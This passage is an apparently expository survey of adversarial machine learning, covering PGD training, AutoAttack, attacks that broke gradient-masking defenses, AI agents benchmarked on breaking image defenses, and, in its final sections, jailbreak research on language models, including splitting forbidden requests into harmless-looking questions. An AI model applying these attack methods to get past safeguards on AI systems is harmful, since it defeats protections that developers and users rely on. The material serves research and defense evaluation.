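Ties between worst-case attacks also cause problems. Mądry and colleagues had concluded that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case example lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the loss rises however small the step. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has weights u and v, both now at zero, and two attacks tie for worst, one giving a loss of 2u + v and the other v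 − u. Stepping against the first gradient to (−2, −1) lowers the first loss but raises the second from 0 to 1. Reducing v alone would have lowered both. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the correct reading of the theorem, and robustness rose faster in the early stages. But plain PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, a standard rescaling of internal values. Latorre and colleagues said that current theory could not explain this, and the case for PGD training is therefore mainly experimental.

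### What the first experiments found

One worry was that PGD might miss much worse adversarial examples elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no first-order attack (one that uses only gradients) would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all first-order attacks.

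The clustering appeared in ordinary networks as well as robust ones, so it is evidence about the attack but reveals little about the network. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) likewise found that small classifiers of clothing images had similar average loss curves under PGD even though their robustness differed substantially.

PGD training worked better with larger networks. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterative examples on ImageNet without success, and suspected they needed much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks, which did well with ordinary training, gave the same answer for every image when trained with PGD. Larger networks learned to classify both clean and attacked digits. On CIFAR-10, widening the layers tenfold raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%. It raised robust accuracy, the share of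 test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, from 43.7% to 45.8%.

These are the results for the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network shows label leaking again, and offers no protection at all against PGD.

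On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, the PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Digits are a special case, however. The network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and each did little more than apply a brightness threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. Tramèr and colleagues argued that converting digits to pure black and white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Thresholds may not be the whole explanation, since Mądry and colleagues had no success when they built comparable features in by hand. But no such shortcut is available for colour photographs, so the CIFAR-10 result is more informative. Mądry and colleagues called that result "still far from satisfactory".

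### AutoAttack and the conjecture

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave the conjecture a harder test. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network's logits are large, as it had with defensive distillation. Their test suite, AutoAttack, needs no tuning for each defense and combines four attacks:

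- APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong one.
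- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the network's output scores and keeps the changes that help.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

In its basic, untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where z_y is the correct class's logit. If the logits are 5, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the value is −3/4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −3/4, so large logits cannot hide the gradient in this way.

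Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defenses. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks lost little robust accuracy, keeping 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on MNIST. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had also failed to break PGD training in their 2018 case study.

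The conjecture has held up well for networks trained with PGD in the standard way, but it fails as a general rule. A 2020 defense by Zhang and Xu kept 71.40% accuracy against APGD-CE but only 37.54% against targeted APGD-DLR. Both attacks use only gradients, so resisting PGD with one loss did not mean resisting it with another. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the most effective single attack was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for either form of APGD. The conjecture does not cover attacks without gradients, but a real attacker may use them.

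### Progress since 2017

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and others set up, ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its 186 robust models in July 2026. The highest robust accuracies then were 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, both from a 2024 method called MeanSparse. The table compares them with earlier networks that Croce and Hein measured:

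| Dataset and budget | Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | PGD training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | With extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | Adversarial training, 2019 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

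More data brought the first large gain. Robust classification seems to need many more training examples than ordinary classification, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Researchers first added unlabelled photographs and later images from generative models, up to 100 million in one case. They also used much larger networks. MeanSparse takes a network already trained to be robust and removes small variations in its internal features.

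Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far this approach could go by training WideResNets, a family of wide image networks, on large synthetic versions of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images, but their fitted curves levelled off near 90%. Part of the reason is that an attack within the budget sometimes changes a tiny CIFAR-10 image so much that people misread it too. A perfect score at ε = 8 is therefore the wrong target, because it would require networks to predict the original label even when that label is no longer clearly right.

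The predicted 90% plateau is extrapolated from networks that score far lower, and leaderboard results since the prediction have provided little evidence for or against it. In July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, and the best CIFAR-10 result was still about 15 points below the plateau.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel collected these baselines. On average, the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8 was 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Compared with the best ordinary classifier of any design, the average gap was 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, 17.9 on ImageNet and 29.5 on CIFAR-100.

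The comparison with similar designs is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, but it is imprecise. The baselines are published results from models trained with different methods, and for about half the models Bunzel had to substitute a related design. On CIFAR-10, using only exact matches barely changes the average drop, which is then 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues' wide network, compared with an identical design, dropped by the same amount, from 95.2% to 87.3%. On CIFAR-100, using only exact matches reduces the average drop to 14.0 points, but only ten models have one.

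Newer robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. That difference may be too large for a user who rarely faces an attacker.

### Other kinds of change

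PGD training protects mainly against the changes it trains on. Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed that one-step training with a fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, so they drew a new ε at random for each image. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. They reported that it also resisted changes limited by L2 distance, but PGD had greatly overestimated that resistance, and attacks that use no gradients later fooled the network with much smaller changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise endorses adversarial training only against the type of perturbation used in training.

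The same problem arises with changes that anyone can see. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned a standard network, ResNet50, on the altered images. The network learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours. Six people shown patterned images from ten easily distinguished classes averaged above 93% accuracy even at the hardest setting.

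Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 existing models on visible changes, including patterns, image corruptions and artistic styles. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 points in the attacks' average success rate, compared with 13.4 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger collections. None of these attacks limited the size of the pixel changes, so the results cannot be compared with RobustBench scores, and a high RobustBench rank is little evidence of how a model would handle these attacks.

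## 2018 onward: defenses that hide the gradient, and how they were broken

PGD training takes several times the usual computation and lowers accuracy on clean images, so researchers kept looking for other defenses. Many of those they proposed clean up or randomize an image before it reaches the classifier. By 2018 researchers routinely tested such defenses with iterative attacks, and several seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues found that in most cases the attacks had failed only because they had no useful gradient to follow. They called this obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defense's design. The gradient can be missing or wrong, it can be random, or it can shrink or grow out of control.

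### Shattered gradients

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong, usually because an operation makes sudden jumps. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.73 becomes 0.7. Raising the pixel by 0.001 still gives 0.7, so the loss does not change, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. JPEG compression also rounds values and causes the same problem.

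Athalye and colleagues' answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Backpropagation consists of a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. BPDA leaves the defense unchanged in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. A defense g that cleans up images should leave most of each image alone, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest approximation treats g as if it did nothing:

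∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Here f is the classifier. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at 0.7. If it is positive, the attacker raises the original pixel by 0.01, even though this does not yet change the output. After three such steps the pixel is at 0.76, which rounds to 0.8. The attacker has changed the pixel by 0.03, just within a budget of ε = 8, but the classifier's input has changed by 0.1.

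BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward pass must use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and useless against another.

Thermometer encoding shows how misleading a shattered gradient can be. Buckman and others designed it to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually changes no entries, so ordinary PGD does not work. Buckman and others therefore wrote their own iterative attack for encoded images and also used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, they reported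 50% robust accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

Their own tests showed that the white-box attack was not the strongest available. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy from 80% to 67%, and a white-box attacker can use transferred examples too.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step in the encoding with a ramp. The real entry jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel value passes its threshold, while the ramp stays at 0 up to the threshold and then rises steadily. For a pixel at 0.66, the six lower ramps all slope upwards, so a gradient can pass through them to the pixel. This attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is worse than PGD training without the encoding. That network had been trained against a weak attack and, like the networks trained on FGSM, resisted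 little else. With the encoding alone, accuracy fell to 1% at ε = 4 and to zero at ε = 8.

### Random gradients

Other defenses randomly alter each image or switch off random parts of the network. The attacker may know how the defense makes these random choices but can't predict the next one. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +5 for half of the choices and −3 for the other half. The average is +1, so raising the pixel's value helps the attacker on average, but the gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. Averaging the gradient over ten draws gives the right sign about 83% of the time.

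Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over many random draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker only has to compute several gradients at each step and average them.

The technique came from work on physical objects. Kurakin and colleagues' iterative examples had lost much of their effect when printed and photographed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) wanted to make objects that would fool a classifier from almost any angle. They optimized the colour pattern on the surface of a 3-D computer model. At each step, a renderer drew the model in 40 poses with varying distance, lighting and background. In any one pose, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of colours in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient passes easily from the picture back to the pattern. For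 objects they meant to print, they also simulated camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

They printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. Fooling the classifier from a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the pattern.

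Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation (EOT) to average gradients over a defense's random choices, as it had been used to average over camera angles. One ImageNet defense enlarged each image to a random size and padded it with a random border. Its designers had attacked a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 8, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times. Another defense, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random units inside the network. Its designers had tested only one-step attacks. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to zero as well.

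### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defenses run a long loop on every image before classifying it. Backpropagation must go through every round of the loop, and each round multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over a hundred rounds, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger.

Defense-GAN, for example, relies on a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image of a digit. For each input, Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, and the classifier labels G(z) instead. Because the generator has learned to make only natural-looking digits, G(z) should no longer contain the adversarial change.

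An attacker can avoid the loop by reparameterization, searching over z instead of pixels for an image G(z) that looks like the original digit but gets the wrong label. If the defense's own search were perfect, it would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker only needs a gradient through a single pass of the generator. Athalye and colleagues found a suitable image every time, with an average distortion about 1.5 times what was needed to fool an undefended classifier.

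Reparameterization showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but the attack failed against the defense as built because its search slightly alters even images that came from the generator. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, treating the whole search as if it returned its input, and succeeded on 45% of digits. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, which cleans up images with a different kind of generative model. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

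### Nine defenses from one conference

These defenses all came from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a formal proof, so they did not pick easy targets. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

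| Defense | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
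| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Each figure is for the defense alone, without any adversarial training its designers suggested adding. Defense-GAN's 55% on digits is not a better result than PGD training's 47% on photographs, because digits are much easier to defend. The cascade result is for ε = 4, where PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy.

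The input transformations included JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean ones. The designers had found that the best of them kept more than 60% accuracy in tests, and they thought the randomness was especially important. Using BPDA and EOT together, attackers made the classifier give their chosen label every time.

Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure used to detect adversarial images, based on how far an image's hidden-layer values lie from those of its nearest neighbours. Its designers had tried to evade it and failed completely, because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image changes, so a gradient based on the current ones points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of them as natural,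 compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defense is hiding its gradients:

1. One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
3. An attack with no limit on the change does not always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
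5. A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

A defense may be hiding its gradient if a stronger attack misses adversarial examples that a weaker one finds, or if an attack fails when it should easily succeed. In Defense-GAN's original tests, for instance, an attack allowed to change the input without limit fooled the strongest version of the defense less than 5% of the time.

Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected with a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defense adds random noise inside the network, learns how much to add, and uses adversarial training as well. It shows none of the five signs. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4, with and without the noise:

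| Network | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with EOT, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.12% | 50.94% | no randomness to average |
| With noise in each layer's weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten points of robust accuracy, but under an attack that averages it out, the network did worse than one without noise. The same reversal appeared in a vision transformer tested on all 1,000 classes. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case. A defense that shows one of them has probably not faced a strong enough attack, but the absence of signs is weak evidence that the attack was strong enough. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT attacks to the test, but acknowledged that the test might still miss some cases.

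### Adaptive attacks after 2018

Athalye and colleagues' main advice was that designers should fully specify their defense before writing an adaptive attack against it, and finish their evaluation with that attack. If they then change the defense, they need a new attack. They should also not count an attack's running time as protection, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

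Many designers did not manage this. In 2020 Tramèr and others broke thirteen more defenses. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defenses for systems that look up documents, draws the same lesson from their work and adds that the attacker must be free to change strategy in response. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that later evaluations often exposed flawed defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out.

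Diffusion-based purification updates PixelDefend's idea. A diffusion model turns noise into realistic images by removing a little of the noise at a time. The defense adds noise to the incoming image, which should mask the adversarial change, and then has the model remove the noise before classification. An attacker must therefore deal with random gradients and compute them through a long loop. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, earlier tests had computed the gradient through this loop incorrectly and tried too few random draws. The DiffBreak study by Kassis and others (2025) corrected both faults, and the defense's robustness collapsed, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several purified copies. DiffHammer, a separate study, reached the same conclusion.

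The techniques from 2018 still work on simpler defenses. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on images of web-shop pages meant for AI agents. When the defense was JPEG compression, BPDA cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3%. When the defense added random noise, averaging over just two noise draws per step cut accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1%. The higher figures come from attackers who did not know about the defense. The margins of error are wide, more than ten points either way for those higher figures, but the drops are larger.

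Certified defenses avoid this cycle by proving that no change within a stated budget can alter the classifier's answer for a given image, although some of these guarantees hold only with high probability. Schwinn and colleagues note that most certified defenses either do not scale to large datasets or add a great deal of computation. The robustness they guarantee also remains well below the robustness estimated from attacks.

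### Letting AI agents do the attacking

Breaking defenses takes expert work, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defense and asked them for images that fool the defended classifier. The result is easy to check by running the classifier on the images.

Carlini and colleagues report in the preprint that they started from more than 600,000 papers and ended with 46 whose defenses they could run, in 51 implementations. Most of the other code they tried did not work after a few hours of effort. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, also real defenses but rewritten to be short and clear.

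In the final version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real implementations, while the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%, so the exercises alone would have shown little of the improvement between the two models. Since the exercises also use published ideas, much of the difficulty of the real implementations seems to come from untidy research code.

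Those scores come from old models. In *Claudini* (2026), autonomous AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, so current agents could probably score above 37% against image defenses.

### Language models

Several of these researchers have since turned to language models, where the same pattern has appeared. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defenses with adaptive attacks.

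*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, 2026) argues that the problem has become harder to define, solve and measure. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer forbids. Unlike a wrong label, harmful content has no formal definition, and the attacker may use any prompt, so there is no budget limiting how much the input can change. Attackers also cannot adjust words in small steps along a gradient, as they can pixels, and the paper cites 2024 work in which people found better attacks than algorithms did. Without a reliable automatic attack to train against, defenders cannot copy PGD training. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes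 results hard to repeat.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to output "cat" for some pictures and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that security against the most capable attackers has barely improved.

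Schwinn and colleagues identify similar problems but focus on what to change. They want researchers to study smaller problems with measurable outcomes, use open models that others can test, and score different harms separately. For example, a benchmark that counts copied text as a security failure may penalize a model whose developer never tried to prevent copying. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for scientific understanding, but see value in looser demonstrations when the danger is clear and immediate.

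One of the five warning signs is an unlimited attack that fails. Such an attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so a failure means the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automatic attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no defense. A failed attack on a language model is therefore weak evidence that a defense works, and researchers need better measurements because they have lost one of their simplest ways to notice a faulty test.
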